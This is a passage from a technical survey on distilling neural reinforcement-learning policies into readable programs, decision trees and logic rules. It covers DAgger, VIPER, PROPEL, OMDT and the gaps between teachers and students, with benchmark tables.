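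3. The current program drives a lap. For all the readings on that lap, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken, as in DAgger, and the algorithm adds these examples to the data.
4. The algorithm lists templates with a similar structure to the current program, giving priority to shorter ones, and fits their constants. It picks the program e with the smallest total distance from the teacher t over all recorded histories h: d(e, t) = Σ ‖e(h) − t(h)‖.
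5. The new program drives. If its reward is higher than the previous program's, the algorithm returns to step 3. Otherwise it stops and keeps the previous program.

The search uses reward to choose the starting program and to decide when to stop, and it uses distance from the teacher to guide every step in between. Verma and colleagues say the choice of starting program matters a great deal, so they test several by having them drive.

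They also ran the search with parts of the method removed, allowing 12 hours for each attempt. These are the average lap times in minutes and seconds:

| Controller | CG-Speedway-1 (easier) | Aalborg (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Full method | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Without conditions | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Without a teacher | 2:07 | none finished |
| With a teacher but no new states | none finished | none finished |
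| Without the sketch | none finished | none finished |

The teacher halved the lap time on the easier track, and on the harder track the program finished only with the teacher's help. But without step 3, the search did worse with a teacher than without one. Behaviour cloning has the same weakness, and the distance score does not reveal it. The sketch was just as necessary, since much of the program's structure came from people who already knew that PID controllers work well for driving. The teacher helped to fill in the rest.

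The programs also finished four tracks they had not trained on, while the network crashed on all four. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs had an advantage simply because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with half the reward for speed along the track. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track, but about 70% of those also finished each of its two test tracks. On the harder training track, 4 of 15 learned to complete it, and all four also finished both of its test tracks. The original programs probably transferred well in part because they failed to match their teacher's speed. PROPEL, the successor method in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also trains the teacher to stay close to what a program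 can express.

### Learning a sketch from a weak player

A person wrote the sketch for the racing programs. In *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?*, Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis (2022) instead obtained a sketch from recorded play, and the player did not have to be good.

One of their games was Can't Stop, in which players roll dice to advance temporary markers up a set of columns. After each roll, a player either stops, which makes the turn's progress permanent, or rolls again and risks losing it. The task was to write a program that beats one opponent, an established hand-written strategy that a genetic algorithm had improved. Their best search method was simulated annealing, which repeatedly replaces a random part of the current program and keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a worse program, but less often as the search goes on.

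The ordinary version of this search scores a program by its wins in 1,000 matches against the opponent. Medeiros and colleagues first run a one-hour search that scores programs by how closely they resemble a recorded player. Each program that improves the resemblance also plays the opponent, and the one with the most wins becomes the starting point for a second search, which uses only game results and may change any part of the program. The first program is therefore a sketch in a loose sense, since its structure mostly stays the same while the details change.

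Each player's recordings covered only three matches. One player chose its moves at random and won about 2.8% of its games against the opponent. Sketches from this player still worked surprisingly well, though sketches from a human who had won all three matches worked better. Across 30 runs of up to two days each, the programs found by simulated annealing won more than half their matches only when the search started from a sketch.

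Random play helps the search find a program that can decide when to stop. Such a program has to score each temporary marker and add up the scores, a combination that a search starting from nothing rarely finds. The random player stops half the time, so many markers in its recordings have become permanent, and a program can reproduce that outcome only if it also stops sometimes. The second search then determines when the program should stop.

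This depends on how the search measures resemblance. Medeiros and colleagues got worse results from counting matching actions, as most imitation methods do, than from comparing the players' permanent markers at the end of the game. A good player rolls again in most states, so a program that never stops rolling matches nearly all of that player's actions. But it has no permanent markers, so it scores zero when markers are compared. If two players' markers cover 23 positions between them and share 8, the score is 8/23, or about 0.35. VIPER's weights also address the problem of rare but important actions, but they require a teacher with good value estimates, which a random player cannot provide.

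The results were similar in MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build structures and fight. The opponent was COAC, a hand-written program that had won the latest MicroRTS competition. One of the recorded players, A3N, lost every match to COAC. It also controlled its units in finer detail than the programs' language allows, so no program could have copied it exactly. Programs that started from its sketches still won nearly all their matches when the search compared outcomes, such as the number of units of each type. Without sketches, the search never produced a program that beat COAC on the two larger maps.

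How good a teacher must be therefore depends on what the student takes from it. A DAgger student copies its teacher's mistakes, but here the student takes only a rough structure, so the teacher just has to show the relevant behaviour now and then, whether or not the moment is right. In many tasks, a random player can't do even that. A random driver, for example, would leave the track within seconds and record nothing about how to take a corner. The method also relies on a second search, which needs many games that take little compute to run, and it tunes its programs to beat one known opponent, so they may lose to others.

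### Extracting Prolog rules from a network

In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) also starts from an imperfect teacher and uses reward to correct the student. The student is a list of rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the first rule that applies determines the action. In the main test, an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. It earns 1 at the goal and loses 0.01 per step. One resulting rule, paraphrased, is "if the path to the key leads in direction D, move in direction D". Because D is a variable, this rule replaces four separate rules, one for each direction.

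The method has three stages. The game has only 16,944 reachable states, so the *extraction* stage records the action chosen by the teacher, a PPO network, in each one. In larger tasks, DAgger chooses the states. The *induction* stage adds rules one at a time, with up to three added conditions each. It favors rules that apply in many of the states the teacher visits and usually give the teacher's action there. The *expansion* stage then tries adding, deleting and reordering rules, and keeps a change only if it increases the return. It calculates the return exactly by solving a set of equations, so random variation between episodes doesn't affect which changes it keeps.

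Garrido-Merchán ran this 15 times with well-trained teachers and 15 times with teachers whose training had stopped early. With the well-trained teachers, six rules achieved the best possible return, 0.812, in every run before any expansion. With the undertrained teachers, the extracted rules averaged only 0.60 over the middle half of the runs. One or two changes then brought all but one of the runs that fell short to the optimum, and the remaining run ended at 0.811. The final rules beat the undertrained teacher in all 15 runs, by about 0.10 on average, and agreed with it in only about 71% of the states the teacher visited.

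Much of the program's success comes from its hand-written vocabulary. The phrase "the path to the key leads in direction D" stands for a search algorithm that finds the shortest route around walls and locked doors. The readable rules only have to choose what to head for next, and the complete program is 133 lines long. Garrido-Merchán reports no search that starts from an empty rule list, so a teacher may not have been necessary with such a helpful vocabulary.

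A second test shows how much the vocabulary matters. Students learned a similar key-and-door game on an 8×8 grid and then played on 6×6 and 16×16 grids without further training. The Prolog rules, typically nine of them, scored 0.947 and 0.988, about the same as the teacher. Decision trees with the same kind of relational inputs did equally well. Trees that used the row and column numbers of each object had more than 350 leaves and scored zero on both new grids. The relational description of the state allowed both trees and logic programs to transfer. On cart-pole, which has no objects to relate, the rule lists scored on average almost 80 points below ordinary trees and trees from an adapted version of VIPER, and did worse in all 15 runs.

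### Transformers that write the policy directly

All these methods start a new search for every teacher. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) instead trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to produce a formula for a policy directly from its inputs and actions.

Their teachers were simulated animals that live on a grid, eat grass and reproduce. Each animal uses a network with 300 weights to choose one of four moves or stay put, based on 11 numbers that include the amount of grass in each direction and the animal's energy and age. Nobody knows the correct formulas for these networks, so the networks could not serve as training examples. Wang and colleagues instead trained the transformer entirely on 450,100 randomly generated formulas. They ran each formula on random inputs,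 and the transformer learned to recover it from 64 input-action pairs at a time.

They then tested it on 243 evolved animals. The transformer took 0.63 seconds per animal in its fastest setting and 4.08 seconds in a more thorough one. Both settings matched the animals' actions more accurately, on average, than a genetic algorithm that searched for 45 minutes. For one animal it produced

argmax(grass to the left, grass above, grass to the right, age)

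The position of the largest value determines whether the animal moves left, up, right or down. It moves left, up or right, whichever has the most grass, but goes down once its age exceeds all three grass values. The formula did not match the network on 3 of 512 random inputs.

Training took about 28 hours on one graphics processor, about as long as 37 of the 45-minute searches, so the approach saves time mainly when there are many teachers to distil. Changing the formula language also requires retraining the transformer. The choice of animals may make the method look better than it is, since Wang and colleagues kept only those that made the most energy-efficient choice at least 75% of the time, and the formula language can express "go where there is most grass" in six symbols. They also measured agreement on random inputs, which may not resemble what an animal meets during its life. They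 did not test how long the animals would survive if the formulas controlled them, so the effect of compounding errors is unknown.

### Language models as proposers

A general-purpose language model can also write candidate programs without recordings from a teacher. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini to write policies in Python. Their system runs each program, records its return and turns its behaviour into images. It then prompts the model with some of the better programs and their images, requesting a new strategy, a correction to a visible fault, or better constants. The system keeps the 16 programs with the highest returns. After 2,000 requests, the best programs performed about as well as PPO trained for the same number of episodes, both on lunar lander and on a car-racing game with image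 inputs.

Although the language model is a pretrained black box, it is not a teacher in the sense used here, because it does not choose actions in particular states for the student to copy. The search selects programs only by their return, regardless of whether they agree with the model. In neurally directed program search, the model's counterparts are the person who writes the sketch and the procedure that lists similar programs. The model does bring outside knowledge, so a search without a teacher does not necessarily start from scratch. Lunar lander, for example, is a standard test problem, and the model's training data probably included ways to solve it.

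A proposer and a teacher can also work together. In *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026), generated code provides the policy's structure, and demonstrations determine its numerical parameters. This division makes sense because language models are often poor at guessing constants. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) addresses that weakness without demonstrations by running a numerical optimiser on the constants during the search. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), models that guide a search in a restricted language still have trouble keeping to its rules.

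Garrido-Merchán tried a language model on three of the weakest Prolog students. Claude found that an unnecessary condition left the agent stranded beside the door without the key. It proposed four changes, all of which raised the return, and all three programs reached the optimum. The automatic search had needed 57 to 98 evaluations per program to reach the optimum, while Claude's proposals needed one or two. Three programs are a small sample, but the exact return check makes it safe to accept proposals from any source. The example also shows a practical benefit of readable students, since Claude could find the fault by reading the rules.

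It is less clear whether proposals can replace a teacher altogether. Hu and colleagues left distillation out of their comparison, partly because having to train a teacher first would have made a fair comparison hard. The closest direct test, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), studies learning algorithms, such as the rule that updates a network's weights, rather than policies. They either fitted formulas to a trained neural version of the algorithm or asked the language model o3-mini to improve a hand-written one. They recommend the language model in nearly all cases where a good starting program exists. For one algorithm, though, the fitted formulas did better on the training tasks and the model's proposals did better on new ones. With about 20 inputs and a basic hand-written starting point, both approaches failed badly. Each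 result comes from a single training run. Because o3-mini was a small model even in 2025, stronger models may cope better with many inputs.

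## When the best copy is not the best simple policy

The *distillation gap* is the return lost between a teacher and the student distilled from it. It varies greatly between tasks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares the returns of seven neural teachers with those of decision trees that learned from them and were limited to a size of 1,024. On cart-pole, acrobot and two versions of mountain car, the trees came within 3% of their teachers' returns. On half-cheetah, the teacher scored 8,898 and the tree 5,023, a loss of 44%.

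A student can also outscore its teacher. On lunar lander, the tree scored 233 and its teacher only 149. This teacher evidently had room to improve, since another reached 262 on a version of the task with continuous engine thrust. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) also reports simple students outperforming their teacher, a network that decides how to reconnect parts of an electricity grid. The paper offers some plausible reasons. The teacher's training was incomplete, and it drew its actions at random from its own probabilities, so it sometimes took a poor one, whereas the students always took the same action in the same state. The students also learned only from moments when the grid was heavily loaded, so they did not use their limited capacity on quiet periods.

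A positive gap can have three causes. The student's form may be too limited to express what the teacher does, the student may receive less information than the teacher, or the fit may be poor because the learner had too few examples or searched badly. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *misspecification* for any case in which the student's policy class does not contain the teacher's policy. It calls the resulting loss irreducible because neither more computation nor a better algorithm removes it.

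Only part of the loss is irreducible in that sense. Let J be the return and π* the best policy in the student's class, given the inputs it receives. Then

J(teacher) − J(student) = [J(teacher) − J(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(student)]

The difference in return between the teacher and π* is what is lost by limiting the student's form and inputs. The difference between π* and the student is return that another student of the same form could have achieved. Bad fitting can cause this second loss, but so can a perfect fit to the wrong target, because the simple policy closest to the teacher may not be the one with the highest return.

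The two coincide when a perfect copy is possible and the teacher is optimal. Short of perfection, closeness guarantees very little, as the T²ε bound for behaviour cloning already suggested. For discounted rewards, Garrido-Merchán proves that the student loses at most

2R ε/(1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward in one step, the teacher always takes its most probable action, and earlier states count for more in the disagreement rate ε. With γ = 0.99 and disagreement in 1% of states, this allows the student to fall from the best possible return to the worst.

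### A fork in the road

An invented example shows how imitation can produce the wrong student. A driver starts at a fork. The narrow road has four bends that require the moves L, R, L, R, and it gives a reward of 10 at the end, but one wrong move ends the trip with 0. The safe road gives a reward of 8 whatever the driver does. The teacher takes the narrow road and gets 10.

The student is a very simple policy that picks a road at the fork and then makes the same move, L or R, at every later step. No such student can get through the narrow road. The best policy of this form takes the safe road and earns 8, so restricting the student to this form lowers the most it can earn by 2.

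The teacher's recording contains five states, the fork and the four bends. The table compares two students whose fixed move is L. (With R the totals are the same.)

| State | Teacher | Narrow-road student | Safe-road student | VIPER's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | narrow | narrow | safe (differs) | 2 |
| Bend 1 | L | L | L | 10 |
| Bend 2 | R | L (differs) | L (differs) | 10 |
| Bend 3 | L | L | L | 10 |
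| Bend 4 | R | L (differs) | L (differs) | 10 |
| **Agreements** | | 3 | 2 | |
| **Weighted loss** | | 20 | 22 | |

Behaviour cloning selects the narrow-road student because it agrees with the teacher 3 times, against 2 for the safe-road student. VIPER weights the fork at 2, because the worse choice there lowers the expected reward from 10 to 8, and each bend at 10, because a wrong move there lowers it from 10 to 0. The narrow-road student then has a loss of 20 and the safe-road student 22, so VIPER also selects the narrow-road student, which fails at the second bend and earns nothing.

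The ranking reverses if we add up each student's losses, V − Q, over the states it would visit. The narrow-road student loses nothing at the fork or the first bend, and 10 at the second bend, where its trip ends. The safe-road student loses 2 at the fork and nothing afterwards. The totals, 10 and 2, are exactly how far the two students fall short of the teacher's return, as follows from the lemma that Bastani and colleagues proved for VIPER.

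The fitting step goes wrong because it scores every candidate on the same list of states. The safe-road student gets a penalty of 20 for mistakes at bends it never reaches. The narrow-road student gets the same penalty, so only the fork separates the candidates. The Q-values at the fork measure the return if the teacher drives the rest of the way, so the narrow road's value is 10, although it is worth 0 to any student in the class.

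Further rounds of DAgger or VIPER do not help. Two students with the same fixed move differ only at the fork, where the narrow-road student agrees with the teacher, so that student has the lower loss on whatever states the algorithm collects. Every round therefore produces a narrow-road student, and picking the round with the best return does not help either. This is consistent with the guarantee for Q-DAgger, which limits the loss relative to the teacher but does not ensure that the algorithm finds the best student in the class. After many rounds, the weighted error in this example is about 10 per episode, so the guarantee allows the student to lose all of the return.

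Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compare the teacher's route in such cases to a tightrope. The student may be unable to reach the teacher's states, or may reach them and be unable to continue. A simulated humanoid may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to get to that point. A robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole but lack the sense of touch to insert it. The fork example is a failure of the second kind. They advise letting the student practise from states that the best policy in its own class would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so they suggest supplementing the teacher's recordings with recordings of weaker policies that the student could reproduce.

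### Optimal small trees against VIPER

Measuring how much return imitation loses this way requires knowing the best return a small tree can achieve. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) computes it for small problems with a method called OMDT. The method needs no teacher, but it needs a complete description of the task: every state, transition probability and reward.

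The method treats the search for a tree as one large optimisation problem. It maximises the total reward, Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), where x(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. One set of constraints keeps these counts consistent with the task by requiring the visits leaving a state to equal the visits that start there plus the discounted visits that arrive from other states. Another set requires each test in the tree to use one input and one threshold, each leaf to have one action, and x(s, a) to be zero unless the leaf that s falls into prescribes a.

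This avoids the mistake at the fork. The values of x describe the tree's own visits, so a state that the tree never reaches has x = 0 and contributes nothing to the objective. A standard solver then searches for the best tree, keeping the best one found so far and an upper bound on the return of any tree of the allowed size. When the best tree's return is within 0.01% of the bound, Vos and Verwer count the tree as optimal.

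They compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 tasks, with trees of depth 3, which have at most 7 tests and 8 leaves. VIPER had an ideal teacher, because they first solved each task exactly and gave VIPER the true Q-values. A weak teacher therefore cannot explain any gap. These are the results for eight of the tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1:

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT, two hours | Proved optimal at depth 3? |
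|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation in three dimensions | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Rebooting computers, second network | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe against random play | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

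Vos and Verwer count OMDT as the winner on 11 of 13 tasks after two hours. Three of those wins are ties at 1.00, so OMDT was ahead on eight tasks, tied on three and behind on two. It proved its tree optimal on seven of the 13 tasks.

Those proofs let us split the distillation gap exactly into the loss from limiting the tree's size and the loss from VIPER's choice of tree. VIPER's choice accounts for most of the gap on both frozen lakes. On the 4×4 lake, VIPER's tree falls 0.33 short of the teacher's return. The best tree of depth 3 falls 0.04 short, so the size limit accounts for 0.04 and VIPER's choice for the other 0.29. On the 8×8 lake, the gap is 0.17, with 0.05 from the size limit and 0.12 from VIPER's choice.

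In the largest lake, VIPER's tree loses return because it uses leaves on states it rarely reaches. The agent crosses a slippery grid from one corner to a goal while avoiding holes, and an attempt to move up takes it left, up or right with equal probability. Vos and Verwer traced 10,000 runs of each policy. The optimal teacher often travels through the right-hand part of the grid, and VIPER's tree has leaves that copy its moves there, but the tree itself hardly ever gets to that part. It then has too few leaves for the left-hand side, where it sends the agent into holes. OMDT's tree uses its leaves on the states it actually reaches and avoids those holes. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, give the same waste of capacity as a reason to optimise trees directly.

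VIPER loses return on XOR for a different reason. The right action depends on a combination of inputs, and no single test looks useful until another is in place, so VIPER's CART learner fails because it chooses tests one at a time. A tree of depth 3 can collect the full return, so the whole loss of 0.66 comes from poor fitting. An exact search for the tree that best copies the teacher should solve XOR too. Vos and Verwer did not include such a learner, so their totals combine two advantages of OMDT, a better objective and a more thorough search. The frozen lake traces are better evidence about the objective than the count of wins.

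OMDT is limited by its speed. After five minutes, its trees were still worse than VIPER's finished trees on seven of the 13 tasks, although VIPER usually took more than half an hour to finish. On tic-tac-toe, VIPER took 21 seconds to find a tree that OMDT could not match in two hours. VIPER also requires only a simulator, whereas OMDT requires a list of every state, which is impossible for most of the control problems in earlier sections because their states are continuous.

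A perfect copy loses no return, but it is no longer small. Vos and Verwer also ran dtcontrol, which builds a tree as large as it needs to reproduce a policy exactly. On the navigation task its tree had 68 tests, while OMDT's tree did equally well with 7.

### Simple policies the teacher never shows

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect without the complication of a greedy tree learner. A robot has to leave a small maze, and each move has a 10% chance of taking it to the wrong neighbouring cell. The best policy needs 12.8 steps on average, and the smallest tree that represents it has depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 needs 13.3 steps. It sends the robot by another route, around a staircase-shaped passage in the upper left, and takes poor actions inside the passage, where the robot seldom ends up. Halving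 the depth of the tree adds half a step, provided that the search can choose a different route from the teacher's.

A teacher can be needlessly complicated even when its return is optimal. Many tasks have several optimal policies, and the solver returns one of them without regard to simplicity. In some of their experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues found optimal policies that fit in a tree of depth 2, while the standard solver's policy did not fit even in a tree of depth 5. A student that copied the solver's policy would need a larger tree without achieving a higher return.

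The program DTPAYNT searches for the best tree up to a given depth. It considers a family of trees at once and computes the best policy that, in each state, takes an action that at least one tree in the family would take. If even this policy is no better than the best tree so far, the program discards the family. Otherwise, a logic solver checks whether a single tree can represent the policy. If none can, the program divides the family in two and repeats the process on each part. DTPAYNT was orders of magnitude faster than OMDT. It can also improve an existing copy. For a model with 1.5 million states, it cut a dtcontrol tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. Copying a teacher can therefore provide a starting point for a search that optimises the return.

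No method can do this with few queries in every task. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a theorem by Jia and others about learners that can ask for the teacher's exact Q-value of any action in any state. For any number C up to 2ᴴ, where H is the length of an episode, there is a class of C policies and a set of tasks in which finding a nearly optimal policy takes a number of queries, to the teacher or a simulator, proportional to C. With 30 steps, C can be about a billion. In such a task, using the teacher's values is hardly better than trying the policies one by one, because the values measure how well the teacher would do after an action and give little information about how well the student would do.

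This is a worst case, and realistic policy classes may have more structure. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how to find the best policy in a class that may not contain an optimal one. The hard constructions rely on policies that differ in a huge number of states, so trying one provides no information about the rest. If every policy in the class differs from a few core policies only in a limited set of states, and the class also meets a second condition on how many states its policies can reach, a manageable number of episodes is enough to compare them all. The theorem does not show whether small trees on practical tasks have this structure.

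### When the student sees less than the teacher

A small tree treats all the states in a leaf alike. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that choosing such a tree amounts to colouring the states and picking one action per colour, which resembles acting without full information. The driver at the fork can likewise be described as a student that cannot see which bend it has reached. Suppose this driver may choose its moves at random. The teacher goes left at half the bends and right at the other half, so the closest copy goes left with probability ½ at each bend. On average, it gets through all four bends once in 16 attempts and earns 0.625, compared with 8 on the safe road.

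Sometimes the student's inputs lack information that the teacher uses. Engineers often train a teacher in simulation with exact positions or a full map, then train a student that has only a camera. A designer may also remove inputs from a student to make it easier to read. The *imitation gap* is the return lost because the teacher acts on information the student lacks. Weihs, Jain and colleagues introduced the term in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) for the mismatch between the two policies, and illustrated it with a task they call the lighthouse.

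An agent starts in the middle of a line of cells numbered from −N to N. The goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only the cells within a distance i and remembers what it has seen. A sensible student picks a direction, walks until it sees the end of the line, and turns around if the goal is not there. The teacher never has to search, so it never demonstrates this behavior.

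The student that imitates the teacher does something much worse. In half of the training cases that look the same to it, the correct label is "left", and in the other half it is "right". Training penalises the student by −log of the probability it gave to the teacher's action. If it goes left with probability q, the average penalty is

−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = ½. The student therefore moves at random until it is close enough to see one end, and then heads straight for the goal.

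When N = 10 and i = 1, the teacher needs 10 steps. The sensible student needs 10 if it guesses correctly and 28 if it does not, or 19 on average. The imitating student wanders at random until it is 9 cells from the middle, which takes 9² = 81 steps on average, and then needs an average of 10 more, for a total of 91. The imitator therefore needs 81 more steps than the teacher, of which 9 are due to the teacher's extra knowledge and 72 to copying. The gap between the two students grows quickly on longer lines, since the sensible student needs 2N − i steps on average and the imitator needs (N − i)² + N.

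Weihs and colleagues prove that if the student's class contains every policy that its observations allow, the best imitator's action probabilities for an observation o are the teacher's probabilities averaged over all the states that produce o, weighted by how often each state occurs in training. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls a teacher *inimitable* if it leaves the student with only such an average. A decision tree with one action per leaf cannot reproduce the average. It takes the majority action, and where the labels are tied, small random differences in the data determine the action. In the lighthouse task, a tree could go right in one cell and left in the next, and so step back and forth between them forever.

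A second task from the same paper resembles the fork. An agent faces four doors. The first opens with a fixed 10-symbol code and always gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change every episode. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. A student without that knowledge learns to choose among the three at random, for an average of −2/3, and never learns the code because the teacher never enters it. In the experiment, pure imitation scored −0.59. Training on reward alone scored 0, because three possible symbols in each position make 59,049 codes and the agent did not find the right one. ADVISOR, Weihs and colleagues' method for deciding state by state whether to imitate, scored 1.

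A teacher that knows more can therefore produce a worse student. In a two-dimensional lighthouse task, Weihs and colleagues trained students by cloning teachers with different ranges of vision, repeating each pairing 25 times. Students were nearly optimal when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did and much worse when it saw even slightly farther, although the largest differences in range were not always the most harmful.

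Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state a condition under which the imitation gap is zero: once the student's observation is known, the teacher's own observation must carry no further information about its action. In symbols, with a for the teacher's action and o for the observations,

a(teacher) ⊥ o(teacher) | o(student)

A student can copy a teacher that sees more than it does, as long as the extra information never changes the teacher's action. VIPER's Pong student could match its teacher because its seven input numbers contained everything on the screen that mattered for moving the paddle. The lighthouse example violates this condition at the first step, where two situations look identical to the student but the teacher acts differently in them. If any such pairs occur in training, no student can bring its imitation loss to zero.

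Meeting the condition does not guarantee a small distillation gap. A student that observes everything may still have too limited a form, like a tree of depth 3 on the frozen lake. Violating the condition also does not always reduce return. If a teacher chooses between two equally good actions based on something the student cannot observe, the student fails to copy that choice but still gets the same return.

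In practice the student can often work out most of what it does not see. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the condition for such cases. The student's uncertainty at each step is 1 minus the probability of the most likely hidden state, given everything the student has observed. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, some student loses at most twice the sum of these uncertainties over the episode. With 20 steps and an average uncertainty of 1%, the loss is at most 0.4. In the lighthouse the uncertainty is ½ at every step until an end comes into view, so after a single step the bound is already 1, the largest possible loss. In the paper's experiments with simulated walkers, dogs and humanoids trained from images, distillation did worse relative to ordinary reinforcement learning as more random noise was added to the motors.

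When a student tree fails to match its teacher, training a large neural network to copy the teacher from only the tree's inputs helps identify the cause. If the network also fails, the likely cause is missing information, and a deeper tree will not help. If the network succeeds, the problem is the tree's form or the way the learner fitted it. More examples and more DAgger rounds can repair only a poor fit. When information is missing, one can give the student more inputs, let it learn from reward, or change the teacher. Mammadov and colleagues restrict the teacher to information the student can recover, and Song and colleagues train the teacher with extra noise.

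## Changing the teacher to suit the student

The teachers in DAgger, VIPER and neurally directed program search finish training before the student starts. At the fork in the road, such a teacher keeps recommending the narrow road even if the student can only repeat one move. The alternative is to keep training the teacher so that it learns behaviour the student can copy.

*A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026), a paper about language models, gives a precise test for such a teacher. It judges the teacher by how one step of imitation changes the student, and ignores the reward the teacher earns itself. The teacher passes if

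imitation step = (1/β) × gradient of the student's own return

for some positive number β, so that imitating the teacher changes the student in the direction that raises its return fastest. The narrow-road teacher earns 10 but fails the test, because the student's return falls as it becomes more likely to choose the narrow road. One kind of teacher that passes starts from the student's own action probabilities and increases those of the more valuable actions.

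### PROPEL: a teacher made from the student's program

PROPEL, the method in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, also makes its teacher by modifying the current student. The student π is a program or tree that outputs numbers, such as a steering angle. The teacher h adds a correction from a neural network f:

h(s) = π(s) + λf(s)

The number λ limits the size of the correction. With λ at 0.1, if the program steers at 0.20 in some state and the network outputs 0.50, the teacher steers at 0.25.

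Each round of PROPEL has three steps:

1. Keep π fixed and train a new network f by reinforcement learning, so that the combined policy does better. Each training step is f ← f − ηλ∇J(π + λf), where η is the step size and J is the expected cost, so lower is better.
2. Let h drive, record its actions, and search for the program that reproduces them most closely.
3. Refine the program with several rounds of DAgger, using h as the teacher. The latest program becomes π for the next round.

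Step 1 avoids the problem that programs have no useful gradient. While π stays fixed, it only adds a known number to the network's output in each state, so ordinary methods can calculate how each weight in the network affects the cost. Steps 2 and 3 are called the *projection*, because they replace h with a nearby policy that a program can express. Many constrained optimisation methods also take a step downhill as if there were no constraint, then move to the nearest permitted point.

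The teacher should be fairly easy to copy because it differs from the current program only by λf. If no program can express the whole correction, the search keeps as much as it can, and the next network starts from the resulting program. Ordinary distillation doesn't allow this second attempt. VIPER and neurally directed program search are in effect versions of PROPEL that project a trained network only once.

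### The guarantee and its assumptions

The paper proves a bound on the average cost of the programs from T rounds:

E[(1/T) Σ J(πₜ)] − J(π*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β)

Here π* is the best program in the class. Unlike DAgger's bound, this one compares the student with the best that its class allows, not with its teacher. The other terms are:

- **σ**, the size of the random error in the estimated gradient;
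- **β**, the size of the systematic error in that estimate;
- **ε**, the largest distance between the program the search finds and the program closest to the teacher.

Suppose σ is 1, β is 0 and the hidden constants are 1. With perfect projections, the average cost is within 0.1 of the best program's after 100 rounds. If every projection is off by 0.04, the bound never falls below 0.2, no matter how many rounds are run, but the projection errors do not accumulate across rounds.

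The proof makes the strong assumption that J is convex, meaning that averaging the actions of two policies never gives a higher cost than the average of their two costs. Driving tasks easily violate this. If one policy passes a rock on the left and another passes it on the right, their average hits the rock. When J is not convex, PROPEL can stop at a program that no small correction improves, even though a very different program would be better. A driver on the wrong road at the fork could get stuck this way. The proof also assumes that the set of programs is convex. The paper suggests ensuring this by choosing at random among several programs, but the mixture would be harder to read than a single program.

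A small ε is also difficult to achieve, because finding the closest program is a hard search problem and PROPEL uses the same heuristics as its predecessors. Such heuristics can fall far short, as when VIPER's tree learner missed a perfect tree of depth 3 on the XOR task. In the worst case, σ can also grow exponentially with the length of the task.

A second version of the bound is meant to show the effect of λ:

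O(λσ√(1/T + ε) + λ²L²)

where L measures how sharply the gradient of J can change. Read literally, it favours making λ as small as possible, since both terms then vanish. That cannot be right, because a network with no influence cannot improve the program. The proof has a further term that grows in proportion to 1/λ, which the final formula leaves out. The sensible reading is that a small λ makes training steadier but slows improvement.

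### Racing results

The experiments used five tracks in TORCS, the car-racing simulator from the earlier work on program search, with 25 training runs per track. The neural baseline was DDPG, a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions, which also supplied the fixed teachers. PROPEL started from a crude hand-written PID controller, except in the last two rows of the table, where it started from a DDPG network. Each entry gives the median lap time in seconds, followed by the number of runs that crashed. A dash means that more than half the runs crashed.

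| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 313 (0) | 323 (0) | 244 (0) | 340 (0) | 403 (0) |
| DDPG network | 79 (6) | 90 (7) | 101 (10) | – (17) | – (23) |
| Program search, fixed teacher | 108 (6) | 127 (7) | 163 (10) | – (17) | – (23) |
| VIPER, fixed teacher | 84 (6) | 88 (7) | 111 (10) | – (17) | – (23) |
| PROPEL, program | 94 (1) | 119 (1) | 147 (3) | 125 (4) | 257 (4) |
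| PROPEL, tree | 78 (1) | 79 (1) | 110 (4) | 119 (6) | 236 (9) |
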